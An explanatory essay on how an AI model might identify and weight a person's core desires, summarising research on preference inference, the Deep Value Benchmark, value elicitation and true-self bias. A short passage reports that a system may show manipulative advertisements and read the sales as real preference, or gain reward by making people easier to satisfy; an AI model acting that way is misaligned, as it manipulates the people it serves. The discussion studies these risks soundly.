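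Any count also depends on how finely someone lists the wants. "Singing lessons" is one want, but "a lesson on Monday and another on Thursday" is two. Chen, Urminsky and Bartels checked for this in an experiment where people listed their own features. Adjusting for how specific each feature was, and for whether it was singular or plural, lowered the average correlation for people describing themselves from 0.24 to 0.22. This suggests that the problem has little effect on averages over many people, but when one person's score is 4 to 3, splitting a single want can still change the winner.

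### Endorsement and years

The third measure is whether Nadia endorses a desire, meaning that she approves of having it after thinking about it calmly. Apart from the regress that arises when approval itself needs approval, this measure gives the wrong answer about the night job, which she endorses because she is mistaken about the pay. It may also be wrong about singing, which she rejects although two of her other wants depend on it. And it cannot rank the four wants she does endorse, because it gives only a yes or no for each.

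An assistant would usually learn what she endorses by asking her, but Byrnes gives a reason to expect a slanted answer. When someone says "I'm going to quit smoking", the thought that motivates her is mainly about saying it, including how it will sound, while quitting itself is in the vague future. Her self-image therefore influences what she says more than what she does, even if she is completely sincere.

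The fourth measure, years held, is how long she has had a desire without a long break. It ranks singing above her brother and cigarettes above money. A mother's love for her day-old baby would score almost nothing, though it may already have rearranged everything else she wants. A core desire is a lasting concern, and whether a desire is lasting depends on how well it would survive the ordinary changes of a life. The years it has been held are evidence of this, but weak evidence when the desire is new or when, as with cigarettes, an addiction explains why it has lasted.

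### Combining the measures

Since each measure fails in some cases, designers might try to combine them, but this is hard because the measures can rank desires differently. The desire to sing is stronger, and more of the person's other wants would lapse without it, but the person endorses the desire to be honest more and has had it longer.

Suppose the assistant counts one want as more central than another if it scores higher on more of the measures. Singing beats cigarettes by two measures to one, with a tie on endorsement, and cigarettes beat the night job by three to one. If this relation were transitive, singing would also beat the night job, but they tie at two each. Noggle accepts in a footnote that centrality may not be perfectly transitive, and this is one way that could happen.

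The problem also arises for other words, such as "healthy", whose application depends on several measures at once. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2024) adapt to such words a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. If each measure supplies only a ranking, and there are at least three things to compare, no method of combining the rankings into one complete and transitive ranking satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that no single measure always prevails.

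One possible solution is to use the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and add them up with weights. For Nadia, we could divide strength by 10, lapsing wants by 4 and years by 20, and count endorsement as 1 or 0. For strength, lapsing wants, endorsement and years, in that order, honesty then scores 0.3, 0, 1 and 1, while singing scores 0.4, 0.5, 0 and 0.9. If strength and years have equal weight, their differences cancel, and honesty is more central provided that endorsement has more than half the weight of lapsing wants. But if we divide lapsing wants by 10 instead of 4, endorsement needs only more than a fifth of the weight. The result can therefore depend on which number we divide by, and we can't work out the right number from facts about Nadia.

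*Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel 2024) examines a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that seems to make matters worse. The theorem concerns combining measures on different kinds of scale, such as a scale that only ranks things and a scale, like length, on which one thing can be twice as great as another. If scores on different kinds of scale cannot be compared, any method of combining them that meets certain plausible conditions must ignore some of the measures. Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem assumes too restrictive a view of how the scales limit the ways scores can be combined. If they are right, an overall ranking is possible, but they do not supply a method and doubt that one method would suit every concept.

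D'Ambrosio and Hedden think that such comparisons are usually vague. Several ways of combining the measures are acceptable, and a comparison is definitely true only if it is true under all of them. Nadia's concern for her brother is definitely more central than her desire for money, because it scores higher on three measures and the same on the fourth. There is no definite answer to whether honesty is more central than singing. Noggle similarly says there is probably no "bright line" between core and periphery. A word can be vague in this way and still be useful, since doctors can recognise healthy people without an exact definition of health.

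Disagreement among the measures also does less harm than the failure of transitivity suggests. Nadia's concern for her brother ranks above each of her other wants on more measures than it ranks below them, so it clearly comes first. The order of the others is unclear, but an assistant seldom needs the full ranking.

Noggle also expects most people to have more than one core. If the two wants that depend on singing are for lessons and a piano, they have nothing to do with her brother, so singing may be a small core of its own. An advisor following the rule to correct peripheral desires in light of the core would then have no single answer about a free evening, which she could use for singing or for her brother. The rule still works for the night job, which helps only her brother.

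### Whether the brain marks the difference

Byrnes argues that core desires do not come from a different part of the mind than other desires. If they did, a scan or a theory of the brain could pick them out. Byrnes describes wanting justice for the oppressed and wanting to sit down after standing too long as "fundamentally built out of the same mind-stuff". Both are thoughts with positive valence, and Byrnes traces the valence of each to innate drives, mainly social ones for justice and energy-saving ones for sitting down. The philosopher Peter Carruthers reports in *On Valence* that support is growing for part of this account, the idea that valence is the common currency of intuitive decisions in humans and other animals.

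If Byrnes is right, we can't define core desires as those that come from reason and peripheral ones as those that come from the body. Their shared basis in valence also helps to explain how a craving can defeat a deep concern at a particular moment. But two desires may not be equally central even if they come from the same process, because centrality depends on how a person's desires are related. Byrnes makes a similar point about valence in general. He compares it to the atoms in bacteria, which we can know about while still having most of biology to learn.

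The claim does show that a measure of dependence has to stop somewhere. If an assistant traced Nadia's wants back to their causes in the brain, it would eventually reach drives such as hunger, the avoidance of pain and the wish to be liked. These drives are much the same in everyone, so they could not show what is distinctive about her. Byrnes distinguishes them from goals. A drive is a circuit that sends out signals in certain situations, while a goal such as getting out of debt uses concepts a person has learned. The count should therefore include wants and goals but not drives.

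Byrnes later qualified the claim about a common source, granting "a kernel of truth" in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* to the idea that urges and endorsed desires have different origins. Byrnes suggests that endorsed desires, roughly those that would impress our friends and idols, come mostly from "Approval Reward", a signal that makes it feel good to have, or imagine having, other people's approval. This is a hypothesis about the brain, but if it is even partly true, it weakens endorsement as a measure of centrality. Nadia, for example, may call singing frivolous because she imagines what the other nurses would say.

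### A cut-off, graded weights or strict priority

Designers also have to decide how to use a centrality score. *ValuePilot* (2025), a system for making decisions that fit a person's values, uses graded weights. In one study, 40 people rated the importance of six values, such as security and fairness, from 0 to 1, and then ranked possible actions in 11 domestic scenarios. These ratings are easy to collect, but each person has to decide what importance means.

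Let c be the centrality of a want, from 0 to 1, and s its felt strength. An assistant could score a plan in any of these ways:

- With a cut-off, it adds up s for every want with c of at least 0.5 and ignores the rest.
- With graded weights, it adds up c × s for every want.
- With strict priority, it compares plans by the wants above the cut-off and uses the others only to break ties.

Suppose c is 0.9 for Nadia's brother, 0.6 for honesty, 0.4 for singing and 0.1 for cigarettes. Plan A beats plan B by 9 to 0 with a cut-off and by 7.2 to 2.5 with graded weights, and it also wins with strict priority. Swapping the scores for honesty and singing would not change any of these results, so the assistant can recommend plan A without settling whether honesty or singing is more central.

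The uncertainty matters if the only choice is between reporting the overpayment and spending it on lessons. Graded weights favour honesty by 1.8 to 1.6, or singing by 2.4 to 1.2 if we swap the scores. The first result is close enough for the assistant to ask Nadia. A cut-off gives 3 to 0 for honesty or 4 to 0 for singing, so the result looks decisive either way, even though a small, debatable change in c reverses it. Nadia might object to weighing honesty at all, since people who value it usually treat it as a limit on how they pursue other things. An assistant could respect this by ruling out dishonest plans before scoring the rest.

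Heathwood objects that giving a deep concern extra weight counts the same loss twice. Graded weights would do this if the assistant gave Nadia's brother a high weight because her other wants depend on him, and then also added those wants to the total. The assistant can avoid this by scoring only what Nadia wants for its own sake. Money and the night job then affect the result only through what they do for her brother.

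The methods differ most over small pleasures. Suppose that an apple or fifteen minutes in the sun has a strength of 2 and a centrality of 0.05, and that a visit to Nadia's brother fully satisfies her concern for him that day. With a cut-off, the pleasures get no weight, so the assistant would have no reason to suggest a sunny bench even if sitting there had no downside for her. Under strict priority, the bench could break a tie, but ties would be rare because nearly everything Nadia does affects her brother a little, and one more minute on the phone to him would outweigh a year of pleasures. Strict priority therefore violates continuity, a condition Hedden and Nebel discuss, which expresses the idea that large enough changes in some respects should be able to make up for a tiny change in another.

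With graded weights, the visit is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and each pleasure is worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so 55 pleasures outweigh a visit. That may be reasonable for one visit, but by the same arithmetic, 5,500 pleasures outweigh a hundred visits. Because pleasures are easy to provide, an assistant could keep supplying them for years and never send Nadia to the hospital.

One repair is to count each further pleasure for slightly less than the one before. If each counts for 2% less, the total for any number of pleasures stays below

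0.1 × (1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + …) = 0.1 / 0.02 = 5

which is less than the value of a visit. People do tire of the same pleasure, but this gives less support for discounting a varied series of them. The result is also very sensitive to the rate. If each pleasure counted for only 1% less than the last, the limit would be 10, and 78 pleasures would outweigh the visit. Designers who chose the rate would in effect be deciding how often Nadia sees her brother, so the assistant should ask her how many pleasant weekends would make up for a missed visit.

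## Whether an AI can learn which desires are core

An assistant can ask Nadia how many pleasant weekends would make up for a missed visit, but it can't ask her about everything. It would have to infer most of what is central to her from what she does and says, and there is a limit in principle to what anyone can infer from behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward, R, and a planner, p. The reward scores outcomes by how much she wants them. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all her biases and lapses. If π is her behaviour, then

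p(R) = π

An AI observes a person's behaviour, π, and has to work out both her reward, R, and the planner, p, that turns R into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer would not help. They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

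### One habit, five explanations

Suppose Nadia smokes in the evening after every hard shift and throws away the rest of the pack the next morning. Each row of the table is a complete explanation of this habit.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To be free of cigarettes | Well in the morning, badly when tired |
| To smoke | Well when tired, badly in the morning |
| Nothing either way | By fixed habit, whatever she wants |
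| To smoke in the evening and throw the pack away in the morning | Perfectly |
| To throw the pack away in the evening and smoke in the morning | Always the worst option |

How the assistant should help depends on which explanation is right. If Nadia wants to be free of cigarettes, it should keep them away from her in the evening, but if she wants to smoke, it should stop her from throwing them away.

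Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the theories that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, the explanations in which Nadia acts from fixed habit, chooses perfectly or always chooses worst are among the simplest possible, since each needs little more than a copy of her behaviour. An explanation in which she errs when tired also has to describe how tiredness affects her. Simplicity also doesn't help to decide whether she wants to be free of cigarettes or wants to smoke, because reversing both the planner and the reward turns one explanation into the other and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

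Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the explanation we would accept is always more complex than these odd ones. A full account of a person must include the size of each of her biases. For instance, an irrelevant number can affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Asking Nadia what she wants does not solve the problem, because her answers are also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that even the order of the questions can change how people judge their own values.

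### Assumptions that break the tie

People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what behaviour is reasonable. Nobody can derive these assumptions from observation alone, so an AI's designers have to supply some.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) examines three candidate assumptions. One is that a person plans the same way in similar situations. This is not enough by itself, because someone could consistently pick the worst option.

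Another assumption is that people choose nearly as well as they could. This rules out the interpretation that Nadia always picks the worst option, but it favours the interpretation that she chooses perfectly and so really wants to smoke every evening. An assistant that relied on this assumption would tend to count any regular lapse as a genuine want.

The remaining candidate is that the AI already knows what the person wants in some situations. Suppose the assistant knows that Nadia wants to pass a nursing exam, and sees that she studies in the morning but gives up when she is tired. It could infer that she chooses badly when tired and apply this to the cigarettes. But Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks. The assistant would also need to know some of her wants before it could learn the others.

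In their tests on simulated agents, learning an agent's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network that did the learning introduced errors that outweighed the benefit. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly treating a systematically biased person as merely erratic can be worse than ignoring her behaviour altogether. It also found that her behaviour can reveal more about what she wants than a perfectly rational person's would, if the AI models her bias correctly.

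Looking at how a person reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Her call fits both motives, but the reasoning behind it would differ. To use this method on Nadia, an AI would have to know what the signals in her brain represent, which is itself a hard problem.

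Core weighting suggests that the AI could also assume a regular choice is more likely to be a mistake when it threatens something on which much else in the person's life depends. Hundreds of Nadia's other choices serve her brother, and smoking threatens her ability to look after him, so the assistant would conclude that she wants to be free of cigarettes. It would also have to assume that she acts sensibly most of the time, since otherwise those hundreds of choices might be failed attempts to harm him. This is a reasonable way to break the tie, but the assistant could not then cite its conclusion about the cigarettes as evidence for core weighting.

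When the evidence doesn't identify a single explanation for what a person does, the assistant should keep several open. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a system that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. A few actions are often too little evidence to identify a single set of preferences, but the system can still reproduce the range of explanations that people offer.

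### What the Deep Value Benchmark found

The proof concerns what is possible in principle. *Deep Value Benchmark* tested what language models do when a person's choices have both a deep and a superficial explanation. Suppose you keep choosing doctors who take time to explain your treatment, and they all happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that you value making informed decisions, or that you like family doctors.

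The benchmark first creates this kind of ambiguity and then removes it. A model reads a series of choices by an invented user, who might always prefer a formal AI tool that avoids harm to an informal one that is fair. The value (avoiding harm) and the surface feature (formality) explain these choices equally well. The model then predicts whether the user would choose an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. The score is the proportion of predictions that follow the value, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

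The researchers used 11 values and 20 pairs of surface features, in eight fields such as health care and finance. They made 400 combinations and wrote ten test questions for each. They asked each question three times, after 5, 20 and 40 example choices, which gave 12,000 prompts for each model.

The average score across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta was 0.30, and every model scored significantly below 0.5. More examples made almost no difference. The smaller version of a model did better than the larger one in three of five pairs, although the differences were small. Telling the models to follow the deep value raised the average to only 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, perhaps because their reasoning often focused on the surface features.

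A score of 0.30 means that the models usually followed the surface feature. The examples supported both explanations equally, so this was not a logical error. Years of empty Sundays likewise supported both meanings of Nadia's instruction in the discussion of inverse reward design. The score of 0.33 is stronger evidence of a weakness, because in that case the models had been told what to look for. They did well when the researchers told them which values the options served, so their difficulty seems to lie in identifying the value behind a set of choices. It is hard to say how well people would do, because the human participants who checked the materials also knew the values in advance.

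All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so 0.30 is not an estimate of what current systems can do. Later work confirms that choices alone do not determine the underlying value. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, in different ways. One copy's documents explained them by affordability, and the other's by a liking for American culture. Both copies were then trained to have those preferences. The first went on to prefer cheaper things in fields such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

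That experiment concerned the values a model acquires, not its inferences about a user, but it suggests that an assistant should learn people's reasons as well as their choices.

Ordinary conversation is one source of such reasons. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a bot for a month, and an AI then used the conversations to predict their answers to a 57-question survey of values. Its predictions agreed moderately well with their answers, but it overestimated how much they valued independence of thought and action and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Participants also objected that it relied too heavily on what they happened to have said. An assistant with this fault would probably miss Nadia's wish to sing, which she seldom mentions.

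### Moral values and central ones

Even a perfect score on the benchmark would not show that a model can find someone's core desires. Six of the benchmark's 11 values are moral duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and keeping faith with others. The other five are social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security and tradition. The researchers wanted to study how people want AI systems to behave, so they chose these values and left out Schwartz's personal values.

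*Deep Value Benchmark* connects depth with identity and describes deep values as second-order desires in Frankfurt's sense. Crowdworkers judged the 11 values to be deeper than the surface features. But they were judging the values in general, not how central each one is to a particular person's life, and the benchmark's users are invented, so nothing can be central to their lives. A real person might care only a little about justice and have built their life around singing. Someone else might see formal manners as part of who they are, although the benchmark counts them as superficial.

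### Inferring values from other values

To learn which of a person's desires are core, an AI needs to know how those desires are connected. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes that an AI should infer people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. For example, we can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, even though we have never seen the cousin near one, because it would threaten the cousin's health.

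The inference also works in the other direction. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, an AI can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid flu. A utility function can record that she values both things, but not that she values one because of the other. De Font-Reaulx therefore divides the value of an outcome into parts:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

V(o) is the total value of outcome o to the person, and r(o) is its value for its own sake. Each Impact term is the value she expects from o's effect on another outcome, x. It comes to

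Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

where the probabilities are the person's own. Suppose good care for her brother is worth 10 to Nadia and poor care is worth 0. She believes that the night job would raise the chance of good care from 0.5 to 0.8. If she doesn't want the job for its own sake, it is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3 to her. When she learns that it pays no better than her present job, the two probabilities become equal and its value falls to zero.

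A model of this kind would give evidence of which desires are central. The assistant could remove Nadia's concern for her brother from the model and see which of her other wants lost their value, which is one candidate measure of centrality. It could do much of this without questioning her, so it would be less likely to influence the result. It would still need to know what she believes and would need another measure for concerns such as honesty.

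Some of the earlier ambiguity also arises here, because different networks can explain the same wants. Nadia might want the night job for the money or to get out of the house in the evening. Offering her a better-paid day job could help separate these explanations, since it would appeal to her only if she wanted the money. The scorpion example is easier because almost everyone values their health, whereas the assistant would need a lot of evidence about Nadia in particular.

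De Font-Reaulx argues for the approach but does not report any test of it. The paper leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if she wants to smoke only because she underestimates the risks. Core weighting resolves that question, but applying it requires an accurate network.

### Questions that help people reflect

An assistant could also help people work out what they think. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a conversational system for this. The user comments on examples of an AI agent's behaviour. A language model then suggests which features the user may be relying on and others to consider. The user responds, then answers a question about the example the system classifies with the least confidence. Finally, the language model uses the whole conversation to predict how the user would judge new cases.

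In one study, 21 people taught the system in conversation what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. They watched an agent gather apples on a grid where other agents had orchards, and after the conversation they labelled 50 further scenarios. The system's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, was 68%. A version without the reflective questions scored 59%. Small neural networks trained separately on 30 labels from each person also scored 59%, whereas the conversational system needed only four examples. A network trained on everyone's labels together scored 48%, which suggests that people meant different things by respect.

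In the other study, nine people judged whom a self-driving car should endanger in an unavoidable accident. The conversational system reached 65%, compared with 53% without reflection. But simple networks did better with 30 labels, reaching 79% when trained on one person and 77% when trained on all nine. So reflection seems most useful when people disagree and there is little data. Both samples were small, and the language model was GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2025.

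The method shows what people say on reflection, but it gives almost no evidence of how central a desire is. An AI could use it to learn what Nadia means by "respectful" without learning whether anything else in her life depends on respect, and the method would work the same way for "tidy".

The system's questions may also have changed what participants in the apple study thought. In interviews, several said that its suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. Participants labelled the test scenarios after the conversation, so the reflective system may have scored well partly because it had influenced their labels. Blair and colleagues regard such changes as part of how people form preferences, and that may be right when someone has never thought about respectful apple-picking. It would be more worrying if a suggestion changed what Nadia thought about her brother.

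A system can also mistake its own influence on people for evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that software may show people manipulative advertisements and conclude from the resulting sales that they really like the product. A system rewarded for satisfying people can also gain by making them easier to satisfy, so designers should avoid basing the reward of the system that questions Nadia on how satisfied she later is.

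### Structured models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual ways of recording values leave out too much. A list of preferences can show that someone puts her career before her relationships, but not whether she does so out of ambition or under pressure from others. Written principles such as "Be helpful" are too vague to settle what an AI should do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam.

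Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick" models of value, which restrict what counts as a value and represent how values are related. A model might exclude anything a person wants only as a means, or anything that has played no part in real moral decisions. It might also represent whether a new value improves on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission.

Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method developed by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Some people who at first wanted to tell her that the Bible forbids it came to focus on whether she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one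 such value to another in that situation, and the method combines their judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair.

This method would rightly exclude Nadia's desire for money, which she wants mainly as a means. But the links in the graph represent judgements about wisdom, not how things in a person's life depend on each other, so they are not evidence of how central a value is. The 89% also doesn't show that the interviews recorded people's values accurately, because people can think a procedure is fair even if it records their values wrongly. Thick models could still be a good format for recording a core, because they can represent, for example, that someone values her health in order to be there for her children.

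Interviews of this kind could also change people's answers. Edelman and colleagues warn that in a long conversation, a user's own values become hard to distinguish from suggestions the user has accepted. They are criticizing approaches that record values as plain text, but the problem seems to apply to their own example too. The interviewer may have uncovered a concern for trusted mentors beneath the appeal to the Bible, or may have led people towards a milder view. Edelman and colleagues describe work on thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

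### An experiment on core weighting

None of these studies compares advice based on a person's core desires with advice based on something else. Researchers could make this comparison with 200 volunteers who each expect to make about ten significant decisions over the next year. At the start, each volunteer would list some 20 things they want. For a month, whenever their phone prompted them, they would record how strongly they felt each want. They would also say which wants they approve of having. To score how central each want is, the researchers would use answers to questions such as "If you no longer cared about your brother, would you still want a better-paid job?"

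The benchmark confuses central values with moral ones, so the researchers would include some volunteers whose central wants, such as singing, had no moral importance and whose moral wants were peripheral. They would focus on decisions where two wants that had always favoured the same action now favoured different ones, as when Nadia's brother moved to a distant hospital.

For each decision, an AI system would give advice using one of four sets of weights, chosen at random: centrality, felt strength, approval, or the volunteer's centrality scores shuffled among their wants. The volunteers would not know which set it had used. A week later and again after six months, they would say whether they were glad of the advice. The phone prompts would also continue to record their mood, because people looking back may think more about their projects than about pleasant afternoons, which would favour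 core weighting. The volunteers would judge their own cases because outsiders might read their own values into someone else's core.

Each set of weights would cover about 500 decisions. Suppose volunteers were glad of the advice 70% of the time when it used centrality and 60% of the time when it used felt strength. Treating the decisions as independent, the standard error of the difference would be

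√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.03

so a difference of 10 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Core weighting would be in trouble if the shuffled scores did just as well. It would also lose much of its point if centrality predicted nothing that felt strength and approval did not. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar check for any value that an AI infers, because something that predicts choices well need not correspond to a stable value.

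The researchers could use the same volunteers to test whether the network is real. Over a year, some volunteers would discover that they had been wrong about something, as Nadia is about the pay for the night job. If the researchers had recorded beforehand which wants depended on the mistaken belief, they could check whether those wants disappeared while the concern behind them remained.

A smaller trial could measure how much the questioning creates the answers. An interviewer would tell a random half of the volunteers who like cycling that they seem to do it mainly to save money, and tell the other half that it seems to be mainly for time alone. If the volunteers' explanations a month later still tended to match what they had been told, the researchers would have to measure centrality without suggesting motives to people.

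## Whether judges of the core read in their own values

One easy way to teach an AI system which desires are core would be to have people read about someone's life and mark the desires that seem central to it. A system trained on their answers would also learn any bias these judges share. Psychologists have looked for such a bias by asking about a person's "true self", the deepest and most essential part of who someone is. Noggle defines the core more exactly, but an ordinary judge would probably take a question about the core to be a question about the true self.

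### The original studies

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to attribute to someone's true self whatever they themselves consider good. In the first of three studies, 130 people read about individuals who had changed for the better, for the worse or in a morally neutral way. A neglectful father might become a loving one, for instance, or the reverse. Participants more often said that a change came from the true self when it was an improvement. The effect was large, with an η² of 0.39 when they had to choose between the true self and a "surface self", and 0.33 when they gave ratings. (η² runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation in answers a factor explains.)

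The second study, with 201 people, used changes that liberals and conservatives see differently, such as an atheist becoming religious. Each group was more inclined to see a person's true self emerging when the change fit the group's own values. The effect was small (η² = 0.04).

In the third study of *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014), some participants read about a man who strongly desires to sleep with other men but concludes, when he thinks it over, that homosexuality is wrong. Others read about a man who feels a strong distaste for gay people but concludes that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable. All participants then said whether the man's belief was part of his true self.

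People who identify the true self with reflection should count the belief as part of it in both cases, and people who identify it with feeling should count it in neither. Instead, liberals tended to count only the accepting belief, and conservatives only the condemning one. A system trained by liberals might therefore help the first man accept his desire, and one trained by conservatives might help him resist it, though both would be presented as serving his core.

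### The replication

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, registered their methods in advance and repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans. They left out the third study partly because it touched on religion. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of four improvements to the true self, compared with 2.14 of four declines and 1.46 of four neutral changes. The effect size (η²) was 0.20 for these choices and 0.22 for ratings, so the effect is real but smaller than it first seemed.

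People attributed more than half of the declines to the true self, so they are willing to see something bad in it. There were also exceptions to the pattern. When a boss changed for the better, 180 of 408 people attributed the change to the true self, compared with 233 of 395 when the boss changed for the worse. Perhaps they suspected that someone had told the boss to behave better.

The political effect was much larger than in the original, with an η² of 0.35. The table gives average ratings, on a nine-point scale, of how much each kind of change came from the person's true self.

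| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 160 independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Part of the increase may come from a change in method. The original study made everyone choose between "liberal" and "conservative", but Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent, which probably left the liberal and conservative groups more sharply opposed.

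These judges had little evidence about the person, and some complained that the stories did not explain why the person had changed. Guessing that a stranger resembles oneself can be sensible without other evidence, but every story began by telling participants that the person was different from them in almost every way. In the third of the original studies, participants also knew what the man felt and believed, and they still disagreed along political lines. Someone with months of evidence about Nadia might do better, though it is unclear how much would be enough.

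The bias does not seem to depend on a positive view of people or on American culture. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues found it even among Americans who had a negative view of humanity, and found effects of similar size in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman add in their review of the field, *The True Self*, that Hindu Indians and Buddhist Tibetans consider moral features more central to a person's essence than any other psychological trait, although Buddhist Tibetans explicitly deny that there is a self. Recruiting judges from many countries would therefore not remove the bias. Judges from countries that disagree about what is good would probably also disagree about what is central.

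### Sandra's three conflicts

Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires appeals largely because of cases in which someone wants to be rid of a craving. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) argues that people's judgements about these cases have nothing to do with that want, and compares three versions of a case about a woman called Sandra.

In the first version, Sandra is addicted to heroin. She wants another hit but wishes she didn't, and many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. In the second, heroin repels her, but she wishes it didn't so that she could join her friends who use it. Knobe reports that people tend to count such an aversion as part of the true self, which they would not do if a desire fell outside the true self whenever its owner rejected it.

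The third version removes the moral difference. Sandra is a student with a strong desire to study subject A. She stays up at night reading about it and writes about it in her journal, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she should study B. According to Knobe, most people see the desire for A as closer to her true self, even though she wishes she didn't have it. Knobe suspects that philosophers missed this because the urges people reject are usually bad.

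Noggle could explain all three judgements differently. Heroin threatens the health, work and friendships that most people's other desires depend on, so a judge might reasonably infer that the aversion protects more of what Sandra cares about. The late nights and the journal suggest that subject A already shapes much of her life. If so, people are judging centrality fairly well. But this explanation fits the political results less well, because liberals and conservatives reached different judgements from the same facts. If both groups were also guessing what the man's life depended on, at least one of them guessed badly.

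Asking judges what someone "values" instead of what belongs to the true self would not avoid the problem. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* describes Jim, who believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and wishes he didn't. People tend to say that he does not value discrimination. In the reversed case, Jim believes he should favour his own race but feels a pull towards equality and wishes he didn't, and people tend to say that he does value equality.

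Moral views also affect what people count as weakness of will. People are less inclined to call someone weak-willed for giving in to a desire if they think the desire is good. If developers paid people to mark which of Nadia's evenings were lapses, the answers could depend on what those people thought of smoking. Outsiders would also be unreliable judges of whether the assistant's advice had worked, because people are less willing to call a contented person happy if they disapprove of how that person lives.

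### What the findings threaten

The experiments measure how people attribute a true self, not what anyone's core contains. Whether a desire supports a person's other desires does not depend on what observers think of it. If doctors tended to overestimate the health of well-dressed patients, we would distrust their diagnoses but keep our definition of health. Similarly, the experiments leave the definition of core weighting unchanged but cast doubt on much of the evidence a system might use to apply it.

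A bias towards believing that people's true selves are good also casts doubt on some of the evidence for the theory, because philosophers defend it with judgements about cases. Randy's core may include friendship, and Fred's may include his hope of being free of hatred, but the bias would lead us to say so even if we were wrong.

The same suspicion applies to Nadia's case. Readers easily agree that her brother is central and her cigarettes are not, partly because caring for a brother is admirable and smoking is not. A better test would be a woman who has spent fifteen years pursuing a grudge against her sister and sometimes feels an impulse to forgive her. Under core weighting, the grudge is central if her work, friendships and plans depend on it. As with Caligula, an assistant could refuse to help her pursue it without pretending that deep down she wants something kinder.

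### Whether language models share the bias

Developers might use a language model as the judge. The closest evidence on how models would do concerns the motives they attribute to people, not what they take to be a person's core. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave five models a story about a physician who discovers that a colleague is billing for services never provided. The physician either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the physician's character across these versions much as two groups of people had.

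However, the models rated the physician's motives more favorably than people did. On a six-point scale, their ratings averaged 1.13 points higher for the wish to help others and 1.07 points lower for the wish to harm the colleague. One of the human groups did not rate a physician who reported the fraud as keener to help others than one who kept quiet, whereas every model's ratings of the two differed, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. These gaps are not necessarily errors, because the physician is invented and has no real motives. They do show that a model's judgments of who is good can match people's even when its ratings of motives differ.

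Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found a similar pattern in four newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. To find its source, they trained probes, simple tools for reading particular information from a model's internal activity, to detect each motive in another model, Gemma 4 12B. They then compared the readings with the model's answers. For self-interest and the wish to harm, the readings roughly matched the answers, so the model did not seem to be hiding a darker view of the physician. For duty and concern for others, the model reported much more than the probes detected.

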